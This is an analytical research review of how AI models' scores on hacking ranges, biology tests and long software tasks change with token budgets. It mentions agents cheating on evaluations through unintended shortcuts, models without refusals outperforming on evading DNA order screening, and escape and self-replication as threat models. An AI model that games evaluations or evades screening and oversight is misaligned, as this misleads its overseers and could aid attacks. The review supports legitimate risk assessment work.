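Because success depends on budget, any estimate of how fast models are improving does too. AISI tracks progress in hacking with an 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. It measured task length by timing experts on over a third of its tasks and using expert estimates for the rest. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

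AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, tracks this measure over time. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. All these estimates use the 2.5-million-token cap.

AISI later recalculated the horizons with 50 million tokens, 20 times the old cap. The horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models, and from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one slightly older model. The sevenfold increase for the best models equals 2.8 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, the same increase would have taken about 13 months of new model releases under the old cap.

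Among models released over the past year, measured progress was also about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Applying that increase to the 4.7-month doubling time would shorten it to about 2.9 months, though the 60% and 4.7-month figures cover different periods.

The trend is steeper at higher token budgets for two reasons. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a low cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and newer models are the ones that could have finished them. Newer models also gain more successes from extra tokens than older models do. A government that monitors progress only with a fixed low budget would underestimate both the capability available to an attacker with more to spend and how fast it is growing.

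The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so a horizon of 14 hours is an extrapolation. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have attempted them for comparison. In May, AISI had warned that without the low cap its models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon.

The two-hour horizon is also hard to reconcile with the results on the longest tasks, unless the models failed on shorter tasks or the figure comes from a trend line fitted to weaker models as well. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, and Mythos Preview solved all six. The rise from 2 to 14 hours is good evidence that the token cap has a large effect, but the factor of seven is unreliable.

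### Where a larger budget brought little

Some models gain almost nothing from a larger budget. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe tests in which government bodies gave hacking tasks to two openly available models, identified only as E and F. The tasks came from two public benchmarks, Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level tasks, and InterCode, a set of 79 easier ones.

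Model E hit its cap of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but doubling the cap to 5 million brought almost no extra successes. Returns had begun to diminish before 1 million. The transcripts suggest that repetition helps explain this. In 55% of its runs, Model E repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next, and in 29% it issued an identical command at least three times in a row. Model F, by contrast, often gave up well before reaching its limit.

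This result deserves less weight than the AISI and Irregular study as evidence of what current frontier models can do. The exercise tested two models, and only Model E had the larger budget on Cybench. The report's references suggest that the work dates from mid-2025, before the models in which AISI first saw large budgets help. The test machines may also have limited the models, since a missing file or broken connection can stop an agent at any budget. On InterCode, a keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of Model E's failed runs and 40% of Model F's.

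These models did better with more attempts but not with longer ones. Over ten attempts at each of the 79 InterCode tasks, Model E succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 39 tasks, and Model F did so for 45. With either model, someone who needed only one success per task would have solved many more tasks than its average score suggests.

Repeated attempts also bring limited gains, as *Cyber-Zero* (2025) shows for a small model with 14 billion parameters trained on hacking tasks. The model solved 7.7% of tasks on one benchmark with a single attempt and 9.6% with two. If it had the same 7.7% chance on every task, two attempts would have solved 14.8%. Instead, it could solve a few tasks repeatedly and failed most of the others both times.

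### The same runs under two spending caps

Stronger models show a wider range of results on Cybench. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Paul Kassianik, Blaine Nelson and Yaron Singer gave each model three attempts at 39 Cybench tasks, with a cap of $2.10 per attempt. They applied a cap of $0.80 to the same runs after the fact, which avoids the random variation that a second set would add.

They did the same with a defensive benchmark, in which the agent answers 31 questions about security logs from two simulated incidents. The scores below are the share of successful attempts on the offensive tasks and the share of available points earned on the defensive ones.

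| Model | Offence, $0.80 cap | Offence, $2.10 cap | Defence, $0.80 cap | Defence, $2.10 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.4% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.1% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 gained almost 19 points on the offensive tasks when its cap was only 2.6 times higher. The 95% interval runs from 10 to 29 points, so the model clearly improved, but the size of the gain is uncertain. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, gained about 10 points. It kept finding solutions after more than 800 tool calls, whereas most models stopped improving after about 50.

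GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points, but it had already solved more than 90% of the tasks under the lower cap, so it had little room to improve. Its nearly flat curve reflects how easy Cybench is for the model more than how well the model uses compute. The model might well gain from a larger budget on harder tasks.

Successes also became more expensive for DeepSeek v4 Flash as its budget grew. Under the $0.80 cap, 89 of its 117 attempts succeeded at a total cost of $30.43, or about 34 cents per success. The higher cap added 12 successes for another $18.45, or about $1.54 each, more than four times the earlier average.

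### Defensive work gains less, but the comparison is weak

Kassianik and his co-authors conclude that a larger budget does not help defensive investigation the way it helps offensive tasks. They say that an agent on a defensive task often uses the extra budget for more searches after it has already missed the crucial piece of evidence.

Their clearest test reran DeepSeek v4 Flash on the defensive questions with a $4.20 cap. The model's score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. But it did not use the extra money, as all the runs together cost $39.29 under the higher cap and $43.50 under the lower one, an average of less than 50 cents per attempt in both cases. The test therefore cannot show what would happen if the model spent more. A separate limit of 250 messages also ended 14 of its 93 attempts under the higher cap.

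The defensive benchmark is also old and public, and some models appear to have memorized parts of it. Without any access to the logs, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 55%. Extra compute does not help with answers a model has already memorized. GPT-5.5 gained more from the higher cap on the defensive questions (6.9 points) than on the offensive tasks (2.6 points), contrary to the study's general conclusion. The study gives reason to suspect that attackers benefit more than defenders from extra compute, but it is too small and uneven to establish that.

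### When the model refuses

More compute does not help if the model refuses the task. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 of its Cybench attempts and scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, the same model scored 87.2% in a later run. The researchers do not attribute the whole difference to verification, because the date and possibly the service behind the model had also changed.

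A model's scaling curve can therefore look very different with safeguards on than with them off. DeepSeek v4 Flash refused nothing, and anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without a provider monitoring its use. The curve without refusals is more relevant to hazard assessment because it describes what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards or obtaining an equally capable open model.

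Developers' publications rarely provide enough information to draw either curve. McFadyen and colleagues cite Meta's safety report on its Muse Spark model as evidence that extra compute improves performance in cybersecurity. But of the 61 published sources they examined for the benchmarks in their study, including developers' reports and public leaderboards, 42 did not state a token limit. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a low score means the model failed or the evaluator stopped too soon.

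### What capture-the-flag tasks leave out

People who write capture-the-flag tasks put a weakness in the target and know that it can be found, so an agent with more compute always has something to find. A real system may have no weakness that the attacker can reach, in which case spending more on compute won't help. But real attackers can often choose among thousands of targets and move on from the difficult ones, which an agent with a single assigned task cannot do.

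The tasks also tell the agent roughly where to look. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a newer kind of test on real systems, with no planted weaknesses and no hints about where or how to attack. Irregular argues that many older exercises have become too easy, and that the rest often rely on already documented weaknesses. More compute might help more on real systems because there is much more to search, or it might help less because the agent gets fewer signs that it is on the right track, and the capture-the-flag curves can't show which.

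The exercises also do not include anyone defending the target. A run of 50 million tokens may involve hundreds of commands and many failed attempts, which have no consequences on a practice machine. On a company's network, any of them might alert the security team, so a long run could be less likely to succeed than a short one. AISI acknowledges that its results do not show how well these abilities would work against defended systems, and that its tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack requires.

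## Does the same hold for a complete attack on a network?

An attacker who breaks into one machine must usually move through the network to reach anything valuable, and each move depends on what an earlier one gained. AISI's April 2026 post *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes real attacks as dozens of linked steps that take skilled people hours, days or weeks. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a study of AI agents attacking a live network, cites the CAIBench benchmark as evidence that performance on isolated tasks does not reliably predict success in a whole operation.

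### Why a chain responds differently to compute

An agent that gets stuck at step 12 of a chain never attempts step 13, whereas failing one of a set of separate exercises doesn't affect the others. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting past each step, its chance of completing 32 steps in a row is 0.95³², or about 19%.

Extra compute can raise the chance of getting past a step, because the agent can make more attempts at it. As an invented example, suppose each attempt at any step works half the time and the agent can make m attempts per step. Its chance of finishing all 32 steps is then (1 − 0.5ᵐ)³².

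| Attempts per step | Chance of passing one step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 7 | 1% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 20 | 36% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 31 | 97% |

On AISI's single hacking exercises, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. Here the chance of a complete attack stays near zero, then rises steeply over just a tripling of the budget. The average number of steps completed starts rising much earlier, so it is a useful warning sign. Real chains are less regular, because their steps differ in difficulty and one very hard step can block an agent whatever its budget.

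### The Last Ones

AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones" to measure this kind of sustained attack. The agent must complete 32 steps in a simulated company network, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each run may use up to 100 million tokens, which is twice the cap on AISI's single exercises but only about 3 million per step if spread evenly.

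The 32 steps fall into nine milestones, and the evaluators record how far each run gets. McFadyen and colleagues report that the agent learns only whether it has completed the whole task, so it must judge for itself whether it is making progress.

In the April tests, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of its 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6's average.

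A month later, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. NIST, the US standards agency, has since published results for Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models.

| Model | Source | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
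| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI, April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | AISI, April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | AISI, May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI, May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | NIST | 17 | 1 of 10 |

All of these runs had the same 100-million-token limit, so the differences between rows come from the models or from chance. There were very few runs, and even if the two Mythos Preview checkpoints were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons.

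Kimi K3's single success may matter more for regulation than its average, because no provider counts the tokens when someone runs an open-weight model on their own machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that the leading open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

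### How much compute a complete attack takes

No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to its July post. Thirty million tokens is about a million per step, or 1.5 million for each hour a human expert would need. An evaluator using the 2.5-million-token cap from AISI's time-horizon tests would have seen no complete attacks.

Models start to make partial progress at much smaller budgets. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes AISI's chart of the average number of steps completed against tokens. The curves for older models such as GPT-4o flatten early, while those for the newest models climb steeply past 1 million tokens.

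In AISI's April chart, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, so their curves could bend at 10 million partly because the sample changes there. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had ten runs over the whole range, so their curves are more reliable.

Because of the 30-million-token minimum, splitting 100 million tokens into ten separate runs of 10 million would have produced no complete attack, whereas a single run of 100 million sometimes produced one. An attacker who could carry progress from one run to the next would avoid this limit, but the published results do not cover that case.

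The cost is modest. McFadyen and colleagues list a limit of about $80 per run for the original study of the range. At that price, Mythos Preview's three successes in ten runs would have cost about $267 each, less than 20 hours of an expert's time at any wage above about $13 an hour. Mythos Preview may have been more expensive to run than the models in the original study, but its cost would have to be many times higher for an expert to be cheaper.

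### Does the newest model still gain at 100 million tokens?

AISI's publications disagree on this. In its April post, AISI reported that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at 100 million tokens and said it expected further gains beyond that. In its May post, which has the results for the newer checkpoint, it also expected larger budgets to help, especially for recent models. But in June, McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer checkpoint's curve had levelled off before the cap.

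Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models in their analysis, had levelled off too. They suggest that it and Mythos Preview levelled off for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached its limit without getting very far, while Mythos Preview reached a high average, though short of the full 32 steps. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 Codex were still improving.

Part of the disagreement comes from the different checkpoints. A model that finishes more of its runs early has less to gain from the last tokens. The plateau test also matters a great deal, because it counts a curve as flat only if the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points.

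With five runs of 32 steps, one extra step in one run adds 0.6 points. With ten runs it adds 0.31, which is still just enough for the curve to count as rising. So a flat curve means that no run earned credit for another step between 50 and 100 million tokens. A rising curve may mean only that one run got slightly further, so the finding that three of five models were still improving is weak evidence of large gains to come.

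The flat curve for Mythos Preview suggests that each of its runs had either finished or got stuck for good by 50 million tokens. No model finished on less than 30 million, so its successful runs must have needed between about 30 and 50 million.

For such a model, starting again works better than continuing. If a run succeeds 60% of the time and the outcome is settled by 50 million tokens, at least one of two runs of that length will succeed 84% of the time, while a single run of 100 million tokens still succeeds only 60% of the time. The estimate is rough because the 60% comes from ten runs. Still, a levelled-off curve for single runs is weak evidence of what an attacker with a larger total budget could do.

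### Cooling Tower

AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the range has seven steps. Cooling Tower proved harder than the 32-step range, so the number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's difficulty.

The April checkpoint of Mythos Preview could not complete it. AISI warned against concluding from this that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck on the range's ordinary computer systems. In any test built as a chain of steps, a failure at an early step leaves the later ones untested.

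The newer checkpoint then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs, the first time any model had done so. AISI used budgets of up to 100 million tokens for its ranges in both rounds. The improvement therefore came from revising the model, and a rule based only on token counts would not have distinguished the two versions.

McFadyen and colleagues include only The Last Ones in their scaling curves. Cooling Tower adds evidence that models are improving, but the evidence that complete attacks depend on compute comes from one simulated network.

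### One network and a few imperfect runs

Ten runs on one range measure how much a model's results vary on that network, but not how much they would vary from one network to another. If a company's network had its hardest step near the start, a model might get stuck there at any budget, while on a network with no very hard steps it might finish with far fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI has only two ranges, so it does not use them to estimate time horizons.

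Faults in the tests can also distort the scores. In July 2026, AISI stopped a comparison of a new range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs, because of a security incident. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in some of the runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that the task had no solution within its scope. Such an error could make a range look harder than it is, and a larger budget would not correct the error.

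Cheating could instead inflate scores. AISI's *Blog* entry for 21 July reports that the institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Longer runs give an agent more time to find unintended shortcuts, which could account for some of the gain from a larger budget. The entry does not report how often cheating happened on the ranges or whether it affected the published success rates.

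### Nobody defends these networks

Both ranges begin after the attacker has access to the network. AISI says the ranges lack active defenders and the defensive tools that real networks often have, and that agents are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once the model has access, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

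Defenders could change the shape of the scaling curve as well as lower it. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions in a 30-million-token run and 1,000 in a 100-million-token run, and each action has a 0.1% chance of getting it detected and shut out. It would escape detection 74% of the time in the shorter run and 37% in the longer one.

Suppose that on an undefended network the larger budget raises its success rate from 20% to 30%. On the defended network, the rate would then fall from about 15% to 11%. These numbers are invented, but they show how success could rise with budget on AISI's ranges and fall on a real network.

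This result depends on agents using extra tokens to take more actions. An agent could instead use them to think more before acting, and attract less attention. More compute would then help against defenders too, possibly more than it does on an undefended range. The existing curves can't show which would happen, because they come from ranges without alarms, where an agent has no reason to be careful.

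Some researchers have begun to test agents against defences. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) gives an AI attacker an entry point and a set of objectives, then compares its performance on a static range with its performance while AI defenders change the network. *Autonomous Adversary* uses a live network of several machines with endpoint protection, software that monitors individual computers for signs of attack. It compares three ways of running the agent, from fully autonomous to expert-defined.

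Neither of those comparisons varies the budget. A scaling curve for a defended network would require running the same attacker at several budgets with the defenders present. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, and in May that it was adding active defences. Its list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes none announcing results from such a range.

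## Does performance on weapons-relevant biology rise with more compute?

Biology rarely gives feedback as fast as hacking, where an agent learns within seconds whether a command worked. That speed is a large part of why a hacking agent can make good use of 50 million tokens. There are also far fewer measurements for biology. Most published tests ran each model at one setting, usually the highest, so unlike the hacking tests, they don't show how performance changes with compute.

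### Questions about laboratory work

The best-known question set is the Virology Capabilities Test, built by SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics. Virologists wrote more than 500 questions about what went wrong or what to do next in problems from their own laboratories. SecureBio kept 322 after peer review, dropping any that non-experts could answer with a web search. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the highest-scoring model in 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole set.

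Scores have since risen. In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, and SecureBio found that it beat every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for the model OpenAI released that summer. These are different models, so the rise from 44% to about 54% doesn't show whether a larger inference budget raises scores.

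Long reasoning seems to matter less here than in mathematics. The first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, months before the first reasoning models. SecureBio thinks models do well because their training text contains the collective opinion of many specialists, which any single specialist knows only in part. If so, a model mostly has to recall the answer, and thinking for longer won't supply a fact it never learned.

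In SecureBio's two assessments, one pair of scores comes close to a comparison of one model at two inference budgets. On World Class Biology, a set of 96 open-ended questions about things only a handful of specialists know, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% ± 3.8 and the ordinary GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% ± 0.8.

The Pro version presumably spends more compute on each answer, but SecureBio does not say how much more, and the two versions may differ in other ways. The seven-point gap is also only about six questions, because each model refused about 16% of the questions. If the margins are standard errors, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. SecureBio's scores for GPT-5.5 on this test differ by almost as much. The pre-release version scored 53%, while the later report implies a score of about 59%, since it puts GPT-5.6 Sol's 68% about nine points ahead of GPT-5.5.

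SecureBio also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on World Class Biology with and without Codex, OpenAI's software for running the model as an agent. The model scored 68% both times. SecureBio changed the software, not the inference budget, though running the model as an agent can let it work for longer.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) assesses biological and chemical capabilities as well as hacking, and it replaces single scores with curves across levels of reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does on a problem. These curves can show whether longer thinking helps, but not what a user would gain from fifty separate attempts.

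The closest controlled results suggest small gains. Longer runs did not improve scores on HealthBench's medical conversations, and o1's score on GPQA's biology questions fell slightly when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers.

The GPT-5.5 virology score fits that pattern. SecureBio ran the test at least ten times and reports a margin of only ±0.3 points. If that is a standard error over ten runs, a single run typically differed from the average by about one point, or three questions. For a model with a 52% chance on every question, the difference would be almost three points. So GPT-5.5 mostly gets the same questions right each time, and taking its most common answer would probably change the score little. There could still be a group of questions that the model gets right one time in twenty, because rare successes add little to the variation. Repeated attempts would help with those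 if the user could recognize the right answer.

It is also unclear what rising scores on such a test would mean. Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, reviewed the biology tests of eight companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They concluded that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but that a high score is ambiguous because question sets leave out so much of real laboratory work. They rated the virology test the most informative of the common ones.

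### Agents doing biology on a computer

SecureBio's *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) is a more realistic test of agents. The study gave eight models software tools and three tasks: designing DNA fragments, getting a DNA order past a supplier's safety screening, and programming a laboratory robot. A program scored the results, with partial credit. Biologists with programming experience did the same tasks, with up to five hours for each.

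| | DNA fragments | Order screening | Laboratory robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | refused | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (refused over half) | refused | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Human experts, average | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The models' lead over the experts is probably overstated, because the tasks required the experts to write code for work they would normally do with dedicated design software. Liu and colleagues found coding mistakes in several of the experts' submissions.

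They did not vary the budget. They ran every model ten times at the highest reasoning setting its provider offered, which was 16,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4 and a label such as "high" or "max" for the newer models. Comparing rows therefore mixes differences between models with differences in how much reasoning each was allowed.

Even a proper scaling curve would show little improvement on two of the jobs, because the best models already score close to full marks. A larger budget seems most likely to help on the screening job, where scores have more room to rise, there is no published method to copy, and an agent can try things out with its software tools. Models also refuse this job most often, so measuring its curve would require an unrestricted model. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without trained refusals set a new record on the job, while the version meant for release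 refused to do it.

Liu and colleagues changed the amount of feedback almost by accident. They asked o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, to write scripts for a real laboratory robot. Whenever a script failed to run, a person gave the model the exact error message. All three experiments worked, a higher success rate than the model had achieved in simulation. The researchers suspect that in simulation the model often didn't check its work, although it had a simulator for doing so.

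A few extra turns helped, as they do in programming. But the errors were programming errors, such as the wrong name for a piece of equipment, and there were only three experiments. The result shows that some jobs classed as biology are mostly software, and the software curves are the better guide to those.

SecureBio has two more agent tests, one on protein design and one on rebuilding published biology software from a scientific paper. On the software test, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. SecureBio's published summary doesn't include a comparison of inference budgets for either test.

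### People working with a model

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of novices on computer-based tasks. Its 57 participants, who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, worked on eight sets of biology tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Some could freely use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while the rest had only the internet.

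Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% after statistical adjustment. The headline figure of 4.16 times more accurate looks like an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two percentages is closer to 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, compared with 22.2% for the experts.

The study comes close to a scaling curve in that participants recorded their best guess at regular intervals, partly so that the researchers could see when the models stopped helping. On most task sets, scores kept rising over the hours for people with models and hardly changed for people without them. On one long virology task, scores with models fell slightly.

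However, an hour of a person's time is a poor measure of compute, because someone might spend it sending forty requests or reading one answer carefully. The participants decided how much to use the models, and those with the hardest questions may have used them most. The available models also changed when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through the study. Zhang and colleagues compared access to models with no access, and no participant had a fixed compute allowance.

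The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology methods, the best model scored 49.2% when asked each question once, while novices with models and plenty of time scored 25.3%. The additional use seems to have been wasted because the novices could not tell good answers from bad ones. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%, but a few participants had found some of its questions posted in full online.

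A trial in a real laboratory gave a much weaker result. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on tasks that modelled a virology workflow. About four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the workflow, which was the main endpoint.

With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. A pooled estimate across the individual tasks put the success rate with models at about 1.4 times the rate without them, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes both no effect and a large one. The trial also used models from mid-2025, a year older than those in SecureBio's recent tests.

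Hong and colleagues' trial can't show whether performance scales with budget either, because it has only two groups, one with models and one without. Even a large benefit from the models would not have shown whether a cheap subscription was enough or heavy use was needed. Nor does the null result show whether participants with ten times the compute would have done better or made the same handling errors, such as dropping samples.

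### Why extra compute may help less in biology

The main theoretical reason to expect weaker gains from more compute is that nobody can check most biological answers without an experiment.

Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability p on each attempt. A user reads the attempts one by one and stops at the first that seems right. The user accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. However many attempts the user can afford, the chance of ending up with a right answer cannot exceed

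p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

If the model is right 5% of the time, and the user accepts 80% of correct answers (a = 0.8) and 20% of wrong ones (b = 0.2), the success rate approaches a limit of about 17% as attempts increase. For a hacker, b is practically zero, so the limit is close to 100%. With a poor judge, the success rate levels off early, and further attempts add almost nothing.

Longer reasoning could still raise the limit by producing better answers. If it raised p from 5% to 10%, the limit would rise from 17% to 31%. The argument is therefore stronger against repeated attempts than against longer reasoning.

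In the novice study, 83% of participants with models tried to verify what the models told them, and about half were unsure when models disagreed. When participants said they were completely confident, they were right about 45% of the time. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which suggests that the novices' own judgement often made the answers worse.

Sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons stress the need for hands-on skill, which people learn by doing, and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg think the sceptics may overstate the importance of hands-on skill, and they point out that many people already have laboratory access. They also quote a critic who argues that repeated real-world testing is unavoidable. More tokens provide neither hands-on skill nor a laboratory, so where these are the obstacle, performance would not rise with compute, even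 at small budgets.

### Replies to this argument

Some biology tasks provide feedback. ABC-Bench scores its tasks automatically, and an agent with similar checks could keep revising its work until it passed, as a hacking agent does. Extra compute might therefore help a great deal with design work done on a computer.

However, the check is only a stand-in for the experiment. In SecureBio's protein test, other AI models estimate whether a design would work. An agent that keeps the best-scoring of ten designs will usually have a good one, but an agent that tries a million may have found one that exploits a flaw in the scoring model. In Liu and colleagues' three robot experiments, the scripts that ran also produced the right DNA, but that was a routine procedure with a well-known result.

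Another reply is that experts can choose among a model's answers even if novices can't. The virology test gives a rough check on this, because the format used for the expert scores had experts judge four to ten statements and pick out every correct one. Experts got the whole list right 22% of the time, which implies that they judged each statement correctly about 69% to 86% of the time, if the judgements are independent. So the 80% in the example above is about what one expert manages.

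Several experts would judge answers better than one. If three independent experts, each correct 80% of the time, all had to accept an answer, the limit would rise from 17% to about 77%. But experts who trained on the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, and a group with three good virologists has less need of a model. Experts may also be becoming less able to judge model answers. SecureBio found some cases in which models consistently disagreed with the expert answer key, and Zhang and colleagues say that even experts can no longer reliably evaluate what the models produce.

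A group with its own laboratory can run the experiments, though slowly. To use invented numbers, a group that can test one answer every two weeks gets through 26 a year. If each answer has a 5% chance of success, the group has a 74% chance of at least one success within the year, and if each has a 10% chance, 94%. Compute would help such a group by improving each answer it tests, but past a certain point the group would have more answers than it had time to test.

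These replies make it likely that biology tasks differ in how much they gain from compute. Jobs that software can check, such as programming a robot, should respond to compute roughly as other programming does. Advice on a failed experiment should respond less, and work at the bench perhaps hardly at all. This is a guess based on how the tasks work, since the data to confirm it are missing. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio researcher Cai (2025) says that biology scores seem to follow the trends in other fields, but he is describing progress from one model to the next, not the effect of a bigger budget for the same model.

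### What experiment would settle it

SecureBio may already have data that would answer part of this question. It runs each model at least ten times on every test question, so publishing how often the model got each one right would let readers calculate pass@k for up to ten attempts without new runs.

A fuller version would take one model, without refusals, and run it on the virology questions and the ABC-Bench jobs at budgets from perhaps 16,000 tokens to 10 million. The researchers would then score the same set of answers in three ways:

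- by pass@k, with the answer key as the judge
- by the answer the model itself picks
- by the answer picked by an expert who hasn't seen the key

If the first line rises with budget and the other two stay flat, the model can produce right answers that nobody can recognise, and the missing-feedback argument holds. If all three rise, performance in biology grows with budget as it does in mathematics.

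That would still not show whether answers that match the key work in the laboratory. To test this, researchers could pick harmless laboratory problems with measurable outcomes, generate solutions at several inference budgets, and have trained technicians carry them out without knowing which budget each came from. Using trained technicians would keep beginners' mistakes from affecting the results, which the novice trials couldn't do.

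Testing whether more compute helps beginners themselves would be much more expensive. It would need at least two groups using the same model, one with a small compute allowance and one with a large one. Each group would need about 430 people for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5% to 10%, and Hong and colleagues had 153 in total. Recruiting people with some laboratory experience would make the trial more practical. If 40% of them finished with the small allowance and 60% with the large one, about 95 people per group would be enough.

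## Can agents do longer autonomous work when given more compute?

Software gives an agent quick feedback that laboratory biology doesn't, so extra compute might affect performance on long programming tasks much as it affects hacking. Evaluators also rely mostly on these tasks to judge whether a model could act dangerously on its own. They can't safely stage a real escape from human control, so they measure abilities that an escape would require or that might bring one closer.

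Long software tasks have by far the most data, but they are only a distant proxy for loss of control, since a model that can do two days of programming may lack both the inclination and the other skills to evade its operators. Automated AI research is a separate concern because a model able to improve its successors might speed up AI development beyond what people can supervise. Self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto machines its developer does not control, is the closest of the three to actual loss of control and has the fewest published measurements.

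### How METR measures long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). To calculate it, METR times paid professionals on a set of tasks and fits a curve to an agent's results on the same tasks:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours.

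The formula has no term for compute, but compute still matters because METR stops each run at a token and time limit and counts a run that stops too early as a failure. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) gives the token limits as 8 million for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the time horizon as a measure of task difficulty, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work unsupervised for 12 hours. It notes that agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. The horizon depends heavily on the type of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, a skill an escaped model might need even to open an account.

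Repeated attempts would raise these scores by a limited amount. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and gets mixed results on the rest. If it passes the mixed ones half the time, one attempt per task would solve about half of all the tasks, and unlimited attempts would solve about two thirds. Solving the remaining third would take longer runs or a better model.

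### Why METR distrusts estimates above 16 hours

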